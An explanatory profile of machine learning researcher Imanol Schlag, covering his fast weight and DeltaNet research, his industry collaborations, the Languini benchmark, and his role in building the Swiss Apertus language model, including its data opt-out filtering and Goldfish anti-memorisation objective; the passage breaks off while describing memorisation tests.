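# Imanol Schlag: from fast weight research at IDSIA to the Apertus language model

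## Education, industry internships and the move to ETH Zurich

Imanol Schlag is a Swiss machine learning researcher at the ETH AI Center in Zurich. He is known mostly for two pieces of work. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) introduced the DeltaNet, a neural network design that corrects the contents of its own short-term memory while it processes text. Schlag and Kazuki Irie share first authorship. He also co-leads Apertus, a language model that SUPSI (2026) describes as fully transparent and as a joint effort of the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

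Schlag began with an apprenticeship in informatics at a Swiss bank. He then took a bachelor's degree in computer science at FHNW, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland, and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. He did his doctoral research in Lugano under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) and SUPSI, the university of applied sciences of Italian-speaking Switzerland, run IDSIA jointly, and Schlag received his doctorate from USI. USI announced the defence of his thesis, *Fast Weight Programmers for Greater Systematic Generalisation in Language*, for 22 May 2023, and he passed with distinction. He became a postdoctoral researcher with Thomas Hofmann at ETH Zurich in October 2023 and a research scientist at the ETH AI Center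 in February 2024.

### Some vocabulary

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the outputs. Afterwards, the weights determine what the network computes.

A language model is a network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

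$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Researchers usually report how well a language model predicts text as its perplexity, the exponential of the average of $-\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$, where lower is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

Almost all large language models use the Transformer, a design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, determines which earlier tokens matter for each token and mixes in information from them. Every earlier token stays available, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, avoid this growth by passing a fixed-size state from one token to the next. However, everything worth keeping has to fit into that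 state. Much of Schlag's research aims to combine some of the advantages of both designs.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on raw text. After pretraining, a model can continue a paragraph but is bad at following instructions, so developers add later stages, called post-training, that teach it to follow instructions and keep to certain norms.

Developers also differ in what they release. Users of a closed model send text to a company's servers and get text back. Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and run the model themselves, but the developer does not publish the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on.

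### Three internships

Schlag lists internships at Microsoft Research, Google Research and Meta FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, but gives no dates for them. He wrote two papers with Microsoft researchers. *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) modified the Transformer's attention, and *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory* (Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber, 2020) added an extra memory to an LSTM. Both papers list IDSIA as his affiliation, so it is unclear how much of either he did at Microsoft.

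According to a footnote in *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (Hutchins et al., 2022), Schlag did part of the work as an intern with Google Research's Blueshift team. He and DeLesley Hutchins contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Yuhuai Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur.

Their model works through a long document in segments of 4,096 tokens, each made of blocks of 512. A token can attend only to the 512 tokens before it, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the document and not to its square. By itself that would leave the model blind to anything further back. So one layer, the tenth of twelve, also carries a set of 512 state vectors from block to block. In that layer the tokens attend to one another and to the state vectors, which brings old information into the current predictions. The state vectors in turn attend to one another and to the tokens, and a gate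 $g$ blends the result $z_t$ into the old state $c_t$:

$$c_{t+1}=g\odot c_t+(1-g)\odot z_t$$

Here $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. In the simplest version, $g$ stays constant after training, so the state is a running average that gives older blocks gradually less weight.

The recurrent layer needs about as much computation as one more ordinary layer, so the fair comparison is with a 13-layer Transformer that has the same attention window. On books from before 1919, the recurrent model did only slightly better, at 3.53 bits per token (the base-2 logarithm of perplexity) against 3.58. The gains were large for a single layer on mathematics papers (1.24 against 1.42) and source code (0.98 against 1.17). The advantage held in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and in the larger ones adding recurrence helped more than doubling the number of weights.

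To see what the model used the memory for, Hutchins and Schlag's group took five books and looked at the four tokens in each where recurrence had helped most. In 17 of the 20 cases the token was a proper name, and in 19 the word did not appear in the attention window. The memory worked, but the model used it largely to look up names. A more complex gate, which could adjust what to keep according to the input, tended to do worse than the running average. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that the layer was not doing much complex reasoning and that using it more fully would take further advances.

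Schlag had a much smaller part in Minerva, Google's 2022 model for mathematics and science problems. Aitor Lewkowycz, Behnam Neyshabur, Guy Gur-Ari and Vedant Misra led the project. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) lists all fourteen authors under Google Research without mentioning internships, and its statement of contributions credits Schlag only with helping to write the paper. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur worked on both Google papers, but this does not establish that Schlag worked on both during the same stay.

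The group built Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's pretrained general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They processed the web pages to preserve formulas that cruder cleaning would have removed. At test time, they showed the model a few worked examples and had it write out a solution step by step. They also sampled many solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer, reasoning that incorrect solutions were less likely to agree with each other.

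On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the largest version of Minerva solved 33.6% with one attempt and 50.3% with the vote over 64 attempts. PaLM at the same size had solved 8.8%, and the best published result before that was 6.9%. On 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, Minerva reached 30.8% with voting. Later models have far surpassed these 2022 results. The group graded only final answers, so they also checked a sample from the middle-sized model by hand and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning. When they changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems, they found no clear drop in accuracy, which is some evidence, though from a small sample, that the model had not memorised the solutions.

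*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023), which came from Schlag's work with Meta's researchers, takes a different approach. It puts an existing model inside an ordinary computer program and involves no training. Five of the seven authors were at Meta AI: Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Asli Celikyilmaz, Wen-tau Yih, Jason Weston and Xian Li. The paper lists Schlag at IDSIA and does not mention an internship, so it documents a collaboration with Meta but not a particular stay there.

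The program, rather than the model, tracks the task's progress. It breaks the task into steps and calls the model once per step, with only the information that step needs. To demonstrate this, the group built a program that uses Wikipedia paragraphs to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea. Answering that question requires knowing how deep the sea is and how far light penetrates, after which the inference is easy. The program used Meta's OPT-175B, which had been pretrained but not post-trained.

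The program first has to find the relevant paragraphs. When asked directly whether a paragraph was relevant to a question, OPT was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and models trained to follow instructions did only a little better. The group instead placed each paragraph before the question, computed the probability the model assigned to the question, and ranked the paragraphs by that probability. Out of 100 paragraphs, the top-ranked one was relevant 79% of the time. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute.

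The program then builds an argument one step at a time, trying a different paragraph as context for each candidate step and extending the most promising chain. A candidate step $S$ scores well if both the paragraph $P$ and the question $Q$ make it more likely. With $\mathrm{nll}$ for the average negative log-probability per token, the program looks for the lowest sum of

$$\Delta_P=\mathrm{nll}(S\mid Q,P)-\mathrm{nll}(S\mid Q),\qquad \Delta_Q=\mathrm{nll}(S\mid Q,P)-\mathrm{nll}(S\mid P)$$

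A low $\Delta_P$ favours steps that use the evidence, and a low $\Delta_Q$ favours steps that stay on topic. Accuracy rose to 66.4%, from 60.1% for a model that only reasoned step by step. Ranking chains by plain likelihood already gave 66.0%, so the score added only 0.4 percentage points. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of having evidence available. OPT reached 81% when given the necessary facts directly, so the program achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

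### The Languini Kitchen and the group of Thomas Hofmann

Researchers had by then proposed many replacements for the Transformer, including Schlag's own, but nobody could say which were worth building at full size because each group had trained on different data and hardware. Most universities could not afford to find out by training large models. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, September 2023) offered a way to compare designs on a small budget. Schlag initiated and led the project and shares first authorship with Aleksandar Stanić of IDSIA, while Schmidhuber and Hofmann advised. The paper already lists Schlag at ETH, with a note that he did part of the work at IDSIA.

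The usual practice was to compare models with equal numbers of weights or equal amounts of arithmetic. Languini gives them equal time. The budget is 6, 12, 24, 48 or 96 hours on one reference processor, an Nvidia RTX 3090, which is a graphics card common in university labs. If a model processes $v$ tokens per second on that card, a budget of $h$ hours lets it train on

$$T=3600\,v\,h$$

tokens. A slow model therefore gets less text to learn from, however elegant it looks on paper.

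The group tried this on two designs, a standard GPT-type Transformer and a simplified LSTM. In an ordinary LSTM, each step depends on the output of the previous one, so the hardware is idle much of the time. The group removed most of that dependence and kept only a simple update that the hardware can compute for several tokens at once. This raised the speed of a small model from about 1,500 tokens per second to 11,000, compared with 55,000 for the Transformer of similar size.

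The Transformer outperformed the LSTM at every compute budget. At 96 hours, the longest run, its perplexity per byte of text (a measure that stays comparable across tokenisations) was 2.03, against 2.22 for the LSTM. But the LSTM improved faster as the budget grew, and Stanić and colleagues extrapolated that it would catch up at roughly 50,000 hours. That is nine more doublings, and the gap was closing by only about 0.02 per doubling, so a small error in either trend would greatly shift the crossing point. The extrapolation is more useful as a reason to test the LSTM at a larger scale than as a forecast.

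The group trained on 158,577 books, about 24 billion tokens, from books3, a collection already used to train several large language models. They filtered the collection for length, language, odd formatting and duplicates, but not for copyright, although it included modern works such as Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels. The group distributed a list of file names and an extraction script, not the books themselves.

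Models split text into tokens, and the project also showed that a quarter of the tokens in a vocabulary of 32,768 differed from others only in capitals, spacing or punctuation, like "the" and "The". A model has to learn each of these separately. Schlag and Hofmann followed this up in a 2024 paper with Schäfer and Pimentel on how near-duplicates affect language models.

Languini's models still had to fit on a single graphics card. The code could not split a model across several processors, because few of its intended users had enough hardware to need that. At the ETH AI Center, Schlag has access to such hardware. He co-leads Apertus and teaches master's graduates to train large networks on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer.

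## Fast weight research and the DeltaNet

The weights of an ordinary neural network stop changing when training ends, so a recurrent network can store information about a text only in the state it passes from one step to the next. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber proposed a system of two networks. The first has ordinary weights. As it processes a text, it keeps changing the weights of the second, and these fast weights serve as a short-term memory. Schmidhuber called these systems fast weight controllers, but researchers now mostly call them fast weight programmers.

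Several researchers had described networks with fast-changing weights in the 1980s. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) points out that none of those networks learned how to change its fast weights. Schmidhuber's slow network learned this by gradient descent, the usual training method.

Fast weights can also store a lot of information. A recurrent layer with 1,000 units passes 1,000 numbers to the next step, but it has a million weights between those units. Generating a million new numbers at every step would be impractical, so the slow network generates two vectors (lists of numbers), $a$ and $b$, and adds their outer product $a\otimes b$ to the fast weights. The outer product is a table of every entry of $a$ multiplied by every entry of $b$, so two lists of 1,000 numbers can change all million weights.

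### Recombining familiar parts

Schlag's thesis was about using such memories for systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, gave the example of a network trained on short stories about people who walk around and pick things up. Mary never picks anything up in the training stories, but other people do. If Mary picks up the milk in a test story, the network should still be able to answer a question about what she is carrying. Recurrent networks tend to get such questions wrong.

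Schlag and Schmidhuber had already presented a paper on gated fast weights at a 2017 workshop. Irie and Gershman group it with other early models, most of which put fast weights inside an LSTM. The 2018 model instead built on tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990 to store symbolic structures in vectors. Smolensky's method required someone to choose the vectors by hand, but the 2018 network learned them from the stories.

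Their network turns "Mary went to the kitchen" into three vectors, roughly for Mary, is-at and kitchen, and adds the outer product of all three to its memory. The result is a cube of numbers instead of a table, which is why the term "third-order" is used. To answer "Where is Mary?", the network multiplies the cube by a vector for Mary and one for the relation, which gives approximately the vector for the kitchen. It can chain up to three such lookups. Any person vector can combine with any relation vector, so in principle the network can handle an unfamiliar pair without further training.

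When Mary moves from the kitchen to the office, the network has to remove the kitchen from memory as her location. It looks up what the memory currently holds for "Mary" and "is-at", subtracts it, and then adds the new location. The DeltaNet uses the same step.

Schlag and Schmidhuber tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks with one-word answers. A single model trained on all the tasks had an average error rate of 1.34% over ten runs, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier model in their comparison. They also changed some of the data so that training and test stories differed systematically, and the model again did better than the previous best. The texts are very simple, however, and the design is based on the assumption that each fact consists of two things and a relation between them.

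Schlag continued this work in two papers with Microsoft researchers. The 2019 mathematics Transformer used tensor products in its attention, and Fast Weight Memory again included a way to replace outdated entries.

### Linear attention is an old idea

In attention, the model multiplies each token's input by three trained matrices to produce three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current query with the keys of all tokens so far and averages their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, strongly favouring the best matches.

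Without the softmax, the output is just a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. That sum can be rearranged:

$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_t)=\Big(\sum_{j\le t}v_j\otimes k_j\Big)q_t$$

The part in brackets does not depend on the query. The model can therefore keep it as a running total and throw the individual tokens away:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t\otimes\phi(k_t),\qquad y_t=W_t\,\phi(q_t)$$

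Here $\phi$ is a function that keeps the matches positive, as softmax would. This is linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It is also a fast weight programmer, in which the trained matrices that produce keys and values are the slow weights and $W_t$ holds the fast weights. The title of the 2021 paper by Schlag and colleagues refers to this equivalence.

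The equivalence does not extend to the standard Transformer, which keeps its softmax. According to Irie and Gershman, the softmax also makes a growing memory worthwhile, since without it a list of keys and values, however long, can do no more than a matrix of fixed size. Linear Transformers also usually divide each output by the sum of the match scores, so that the weights add up to one. The 1990s systems did not do this, and Schlag and colleagues claimed equivalence only "apart from normalisation".

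Most of the algebra had already been published. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had connected a recurrent fast weight system to attention in 2016, and Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues had written linear attention as a running total in 2020. Schlag and colleagues cited both. Their contribution was to treat the matrix as a memory and ask how much it could hold and how a model should edit it.

### Why the memory overloads, and what the delta rule changes

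A lookup returns exactly the right value if the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, because the match between two different keys is then zero. But a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys. Suppose a two-dimensional memory holds 3 under one key and 5 under another at right angles to it. Any third key must overlap with at least one of them. If it lies halfway between them and the additive rule stores 4 under it, looking up the first key returns about 5.8 instead of 3.

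Language models run into this quickly. The smaller of the models in the 2021 paper had memories with 16 dimensions and read 256 tokens at a time. The additive rule also has no way to remove anything. Schlag and colleagues replaced it with

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,\big(v_t-W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The model first looks up what the memory returns for the new key, $W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)$. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, multiplied by $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the slow network computes for each token. Correcting a stored value in proportion to its error is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train networks. The DeltaNet applies the rule to its memory as it processes each token.

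If an empty memory stores 3 and then 5 under the same key of length one, the additive rule adds the two values, so a lookup returns 8. If the delta rule has stored the 3 in full, the error when the 5 arrives is $5-3=2$. With $\beta=1$ the memory changes to $3+2=5$, and with $\beta=0.5$ to $3+1=4$.

At about the same time, Hao Peng and colleagues proposed another solution, which partly fades the whole memory before each write. With $\beta=0.5$, their rule also gives 4 in this example. But if the memory holds a 7 under an unrelated key, their rule reduces it to 3.5, while the delta rule leaves it at 7.

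The delta rule does not increase the memory's capacity, though. In the two-dimensional memory, it would store the 4 correctly under the third key, but the first key would then return about 1.8, which is also wrong. But it lets the model learn which associations to overwrite and set $\beta$ close to zero for tokens that are not worth storing.

Training with this rule diverged unless the group divided each transformed key and query by the sum of its entries. This division keeps the amounts removed and written in balance.

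### The experiments of 2021

Schlag and colleagues first tested how much the additive memory could hold. They gave models a list of key-value pairs and then asked for the value paired with one of the keys. With 64-dimensional keys, ordinary linear attention began making errors at about 60 pairs. The group also designed a $\phi$ that spreads a key over more dimensions. With 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors began when the number of pairs was close to the number of dimensions. Softmax attention, which keeps every pair, did better than all of them, although it was hard to train fully beyond 500 pairs.

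A second test isolated editing. The list had 40 pairs but only 20 different keys, so many keys received new values, and the correct answer was the latest value. The additive rule failed even though the memory had 128 dimensions, far more than it needed. The delta rule learned the task and outperformed two versions of the update from Fast Weight Memory.

The English-to-German translation experiments compared only choices of $\phi$, so they did not test the delta rule. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, a standard Transformer scored 27.7 and the simplest linear attention 26.8. The group's $\phi$ scored 26.9 with 256 dimensions and 27.1 with 512. The Performer, a rival method that approximates softmax with random numbers, scored 25.3 with 256 dimensions but matched the Transformer with 512.

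For language modelling, the group trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 28,000 Wikipedia articles. The test perplexities were:

| Model | 40 million weights | 90 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| DeltaNet | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Linear attention, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |

The delta rule closed about two thirds of the gap to the Transformer in the smaller model but less than half in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the benefit shrinks with scale. Removing the position markers and the extra division by the sum of the matches improved the larger model's result to 31.1. The delta rule was slightly slower than the additive rule, processing 63,000 words per second against 66,000.

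The difference was much larger when the models carried their memory from one stretch of text to the next. Perplexity with the additive rule rose above 260, while the DeltaNet's improved to 29.4. The group also compared the DeltaNet with Transformer-XL, a Transformer that keeps some earlier text in memory. Transformer-XL did worse than the DeltaNet with a memory of the same size (65.5) and slightly worse with one eight times as large (30.1), but better with one almost fifty times as large (25.5).

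### Networks that modify themselves

Irie, Schlag, Róbert Csordás and Schmidhuber extended the design in two papers. In 2021 they replaced the simple fast network with more powerful ones, such as an LSTM, and in another variant fed the fast network's output back into the slow network. In 2022 they built a self-referential weight matrix, based on a 1992 idea of Schmidhuber's, in which a single set of weights generates the changes to itself. They tested it on learning image categories from a few examples and on video games. In *A first-person retrospective (and prospective) on developing fast weight programmers*, Irie (2025) reports that recurrence and self-reference later helped in tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, but marks the DeltaNet's result in that comparison as outdated. Other researchers have since found that the DeltaNet handles more of these tasks if $\beta$ can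 go up to 2. With $\beta=2$, writing a 0 over a 3 gives $3+2(0-3)=-3$, so repeated writes can flip the sign of a stored value, which lets the DeltaNet track, for example, whether a count is odd or even.

### From 90 million to 2.8 trillion weights

The DeltaNet of 2021 was slow to train on long texts. Graphics processors are fast when they can do many calculations at once. The additive rule allows this because it only computes a sum, but with the delta rule, each write depends on what the memory holds at that moment. Irie recalls that the group was not concerned with this kind of efficiency at the time.

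Songlin Yang and colleagues solved the problem in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024). Their method cuts a text into chunks, processes all the tokens within a chunk together, and passes the fast weights from one chunk to the next. This let them train models with 3 billion weights, over thirty times as many as the larger model of 2021. The DeltaNet performed well against other recent recurrent designs.

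In 2025 Yang and colleagues added a gate $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, producing the Gated DeltaNet:

$$W_t=\lambda_tW_{t-1}+\beta_t\,\big(v_t-\lambda_tW_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\otimes\phi(k_t)$$

The delta rule replaces what the memory holds under one key, while the gate adds the kind of fading that Peng's group had proposed, which can weaken everything in the memory at once, for instance when the topic changes. Irie and Gershman note that the gated version does better at language modelling, but that fading hurt performance in their unpublished experiments with some games. They recommend trying both versions.

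The Chinese company Moonshot AI then developed the design further for its Kimi models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, in which each dimension of the key has its own rate of forgetting. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that this becomes the Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal. Yang co-authored *Kimi Linear*.

Their model has 48 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It outperformed a model trained with the same recipe that used only full attention. It also needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Some of its layers still use full attention, so these results support mixing the two kinds of layer but not doing without attention altogether.

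Moonshot kept the mixture when it scaled up. Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to *Kimi K3*, a technical description by SGLang, which develops software for running such models, the model has 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with full attention. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, keeps all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and changes only the 24 full-attention layers. Raschka also lists Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash as using Kimi Delta Attention.

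Researchers are still changing the update rule. In the DeltaNet, $\beta$ sets both how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates these two amounts.

### Credit for the DeltaNet

In the 2026 slide presentation *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag wrote "I invented the DeltaNet" and added that some of the strongest open-weight models currently use it. The claim about its use is fair, although the Kimi models use a modified descendant. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and beat the others in the comparison.

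The "I" is harder to defend, because Schlag shares first authorship of the 2021 paper with Irie, who credits the DeltaNet to all three authors in his slides. But Schlag arguably deserves a large share of the credit for the central idea. The 2018 model already removed an old value before storing a new one. The 2021 paper names Fast Weight Memory, which Irie did not work on, as the inspiration for its update rule. Irie also says that Schlag and Schmidhuber introduced him to fast weight programmers in May 2020.

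Schlag co-invented the DeltaNet, which was a new use of a rule from 1960 in a kind of network from 1991. A parallel algorithm from Yang's group made it practical for large models. Judging by the acknowledgements, Schlag was not involved in that work, though Irie commented on the draft.

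## How Schlag came to lead Apertus, and what he contributed to it

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in October 2023, the month Schlag began his postdoc at ETH. The launch date comes from the software company Panter's write-up of a June 2025 talk by Schlag. By then the initiative involved more than ten academic institutions, over 70 professors and about 800 researchers. A Swiss language model was one of its projects.

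Very few universities have the hardware to train a large language model from scratch. The initiative could use Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano, which contains 10,752 graphics processors (GPUs). CSCS inaugurated Alps in September 2024 but had given machine learning researchers early access in 2023. It dedicated about 1,500 nodes, with four GPUs each, to Apertus.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Apertus 1.0, describes months of repairs to the computing system. Engineers traced unpredictable slowdowns in early runs mainly to slow file storage and a bug in an Nvidia driver. A fault in the Linux kernel crashed whole nodes. Even after these repairs, the group expected a failure every few hours, so it saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps and restarted from the latest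 copy when something broke.

### Schlag's role and team

Schlag leads Apertus with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL. There seems to be no public written account of how he was chosen. All three appear in an episode of the EPFL AI Center's *Inside AI Podcast*, but the Center's summary of the episode doesn't mention how they got their roles.

Schlag was involved in the Swiss AI Initiative by May 2024, when he gave a talk about it and language models to the Swiss publishers' association. The initiative's *All Projects*, a list of projects with computing grants, names him first among the eight academic leads of "Swiss LLM". When Apertus came out, the telecommunications company Swisscom (2025), a partner of the initiative, called him the project's technical lead.

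The Apertus team page on Schlag's website lists 16 student researchers and five research engineers. The engineers work on pretraining, post-training, applications and community outreach. More than 30 other students and postdocs contribute from partner labs at the two universities. Many students develop parts of Apertus for their degrees. m4music's speaker biography, *Dr. Imanol Schlag*, gives the name of his course on training large networks as Large-Scale AI Engineering.

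The technical report names about 100 people, including a core team of 17. Its contributions statement divides them among pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluation and infrastructure. It lists Schlag only under project leadership, with Jaggi and Bosselut, so it doesn't show which technical decisions were his. The papers he co-wrote are better evidence, because the group built ideas from several of them into the model or tried to.

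### The model and what it cost

Apertus 1.0 came out on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The group trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The group had first planned to use 9 trillion tokens.

In his 2026 slides, Schlag put the computing time for training the larger model at three months on 4,096 GPUs, which comes to about 8.8 million GPU hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give about 6 million GPU hours for the main run, excluding failures, downtime and the slow early phase. Schlag's figure matches their estimate for a run on a system that already works, including overheads. The actual run took several months on between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs. They estimate that a 90-day run would use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, all from hydropower.

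Apertus is a dense Transformer with ordinary softmax attention, not a DeltaNet. "Dense" means that it uses all its weights for every token. Each of the 70-billion-parameter model's 80 layers stores keys and values for every token it has processed. At the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, that adds up to more than ten billion numbers, whereas a DeltaNet's memory would stay the same size throughout.

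The group was generally cautious about architecture. It also considered mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but decided that they were still too risky when pretraining began. One benefit of this caution was that training was very stable. The larger model produced an invalid loss value only once, probably because of a hardware fault.

Near the end of pretraining, developers lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and this normally brings a clear improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model improved as expected, but the 70-billion-parameter model hardly did. The group's main hypothesis is that the larger model's learning rate had been too low throughout pretraining, and the tight schedule had left no time to find a better one. If so, the larger model is weaker than it could have been with the same data and hardware.

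### xIELU

Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward part. It multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without this activation function, the two matrices would amount to a single one. Apertus uses xIELU, which Schlag developed with Allen Huang, now one of the project's research engineers:

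$$\mathrm{xIELU}(x)=\frac{x}{2}+\begin{cases}\alpha_p\,x^2 & \text{for positive } x\\ \alpha_n\,(e^x-x-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each layer learns its own $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_n$ during training. xIELU extends squared ReLU, an older function that returns $x^2$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Small changes in a negative input don't change the output of squared ReLU, so they provide no gradient for training. The slope of xIELU is 0.5 at zero, rises steadily for positive inputs, and approaches $0.5-\alpha_n$ as inputs become more negative, so negative inputs still affect the output.

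To measure the gain, the group trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The baseline used SwiGLU, the activation function of Meta's Llama models, and reached a training loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) of 2.037. Switching to xIELU lowered the loss to 1.997, which means about 4% lower perplexity and was the largest improvement from any single change. The comparison looks fair, because the group widened the xIELU layers by half to compensate for xIELU using two matrices instead of SwiGLU's three. But it is a single run at about a fiftieth of the final model's size.

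The second-best result, 2.002, came from a new optimiser, AdEMAMix. A 3-billion-weight model that combined the successful changes matched the baseline's final loss with 30–40% fewer tokens. The group also reran the start of OLMo 2's training on identical data, using the Apertus recipe. OLMo 2 is a fully open American model. The Apertus recipe reached the same loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion weights and 30% fewer at 7 billion. These savings come from the whole recipe, so xIELU accounts for only part of them.

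### The attempt at 8-bit training

Schlag also co-wrote research on FP8 training, which does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This is faster, but 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If a few numbers in a layer are extremely large, those values have to cover a wider range, which leaves less precision for the other numbers.

The group tried FP8 on the 8-billion-parameter model after about 8 trillion tokens. Speed rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second on each GPU, while the loss went up by only about 0.01. Training looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose much more sharply. The group went back to an earlier copy of the model and continued with 16 bits, so the released models do not depend on FP8. The paper that Schlag co-wrote reports more stable FP8 training with a different arrangement of the layers, which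 reduces the extreme values. It came after the Apertus run had started, so the new arrangement could only be used in a later version.

### Applying opt-outs to old crawls

Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to skip. But training collections combine crawls from many years, and developers check these files at the time of crawling, if at all. So a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its articles from 2015 in the collection.

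The Apertus group therefore applied websites' recent refusals to be crawled to data collected years earlier. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. It then fetched the January 2025 robots.txt file for every domain it could still reach. If the file blocked at least one crawler on the group's list, which included crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, the group removed the site's blocked content from every crawl since 2013.

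This reduced the measured English collection by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the multilingual one by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion. Website owners blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, more often than any other.

When the group found no opt-out, it treated the text as permitted. It therefore kept text from sites that had no robots.txt file, had gone offline, or were too small to make the ranking. An owner who opted out in February 2025 was too late for version 1.0. Even so, the filter goes well beyond checking permissions at the time of crawling. Schlag co-wrote a separate study of how such filtering affects a model's performance.

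Further filters replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and in nine languages removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

### The Goldfish objective

A model can also reproduce text that its developers had every right to use. To make this less likely, the group adopted the Goldfish objective, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. Ordinary pretraining counts every token in a text, but the Goldfish objective leaves some out:

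$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L}G_i\,\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text, $G_i$ is 0 for tokens left out of the loss and 1 for all others, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows diverge from the original.

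Apertus leaves out 2% of tokens, or about ten in a passage of 500. If a model guessed each of these correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The gaps have to be in the same places each time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would eventually be trained on every token. So the software decides whether to omit each token using a hash of the 50 tokens before it, a number that is always the same for the same tokens.

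The Goldfish objective showed little sign of making the models worse. In trials, models with 1 and 3 billion weights had similar results with and without it, and at 8 billion weights the Goldfish version did slightly better on nearly all tasks.

### What the memorisation tests found

The test method came from a 2025 study by Yixuan Xu, Antoni-Joan Solergibert, Bosselut and Schlag. During pretraining, the Apertus group mixed in passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and repeated them between 1 and 128 times. Afterwards, the group gave the pretrained models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they produced with the original.

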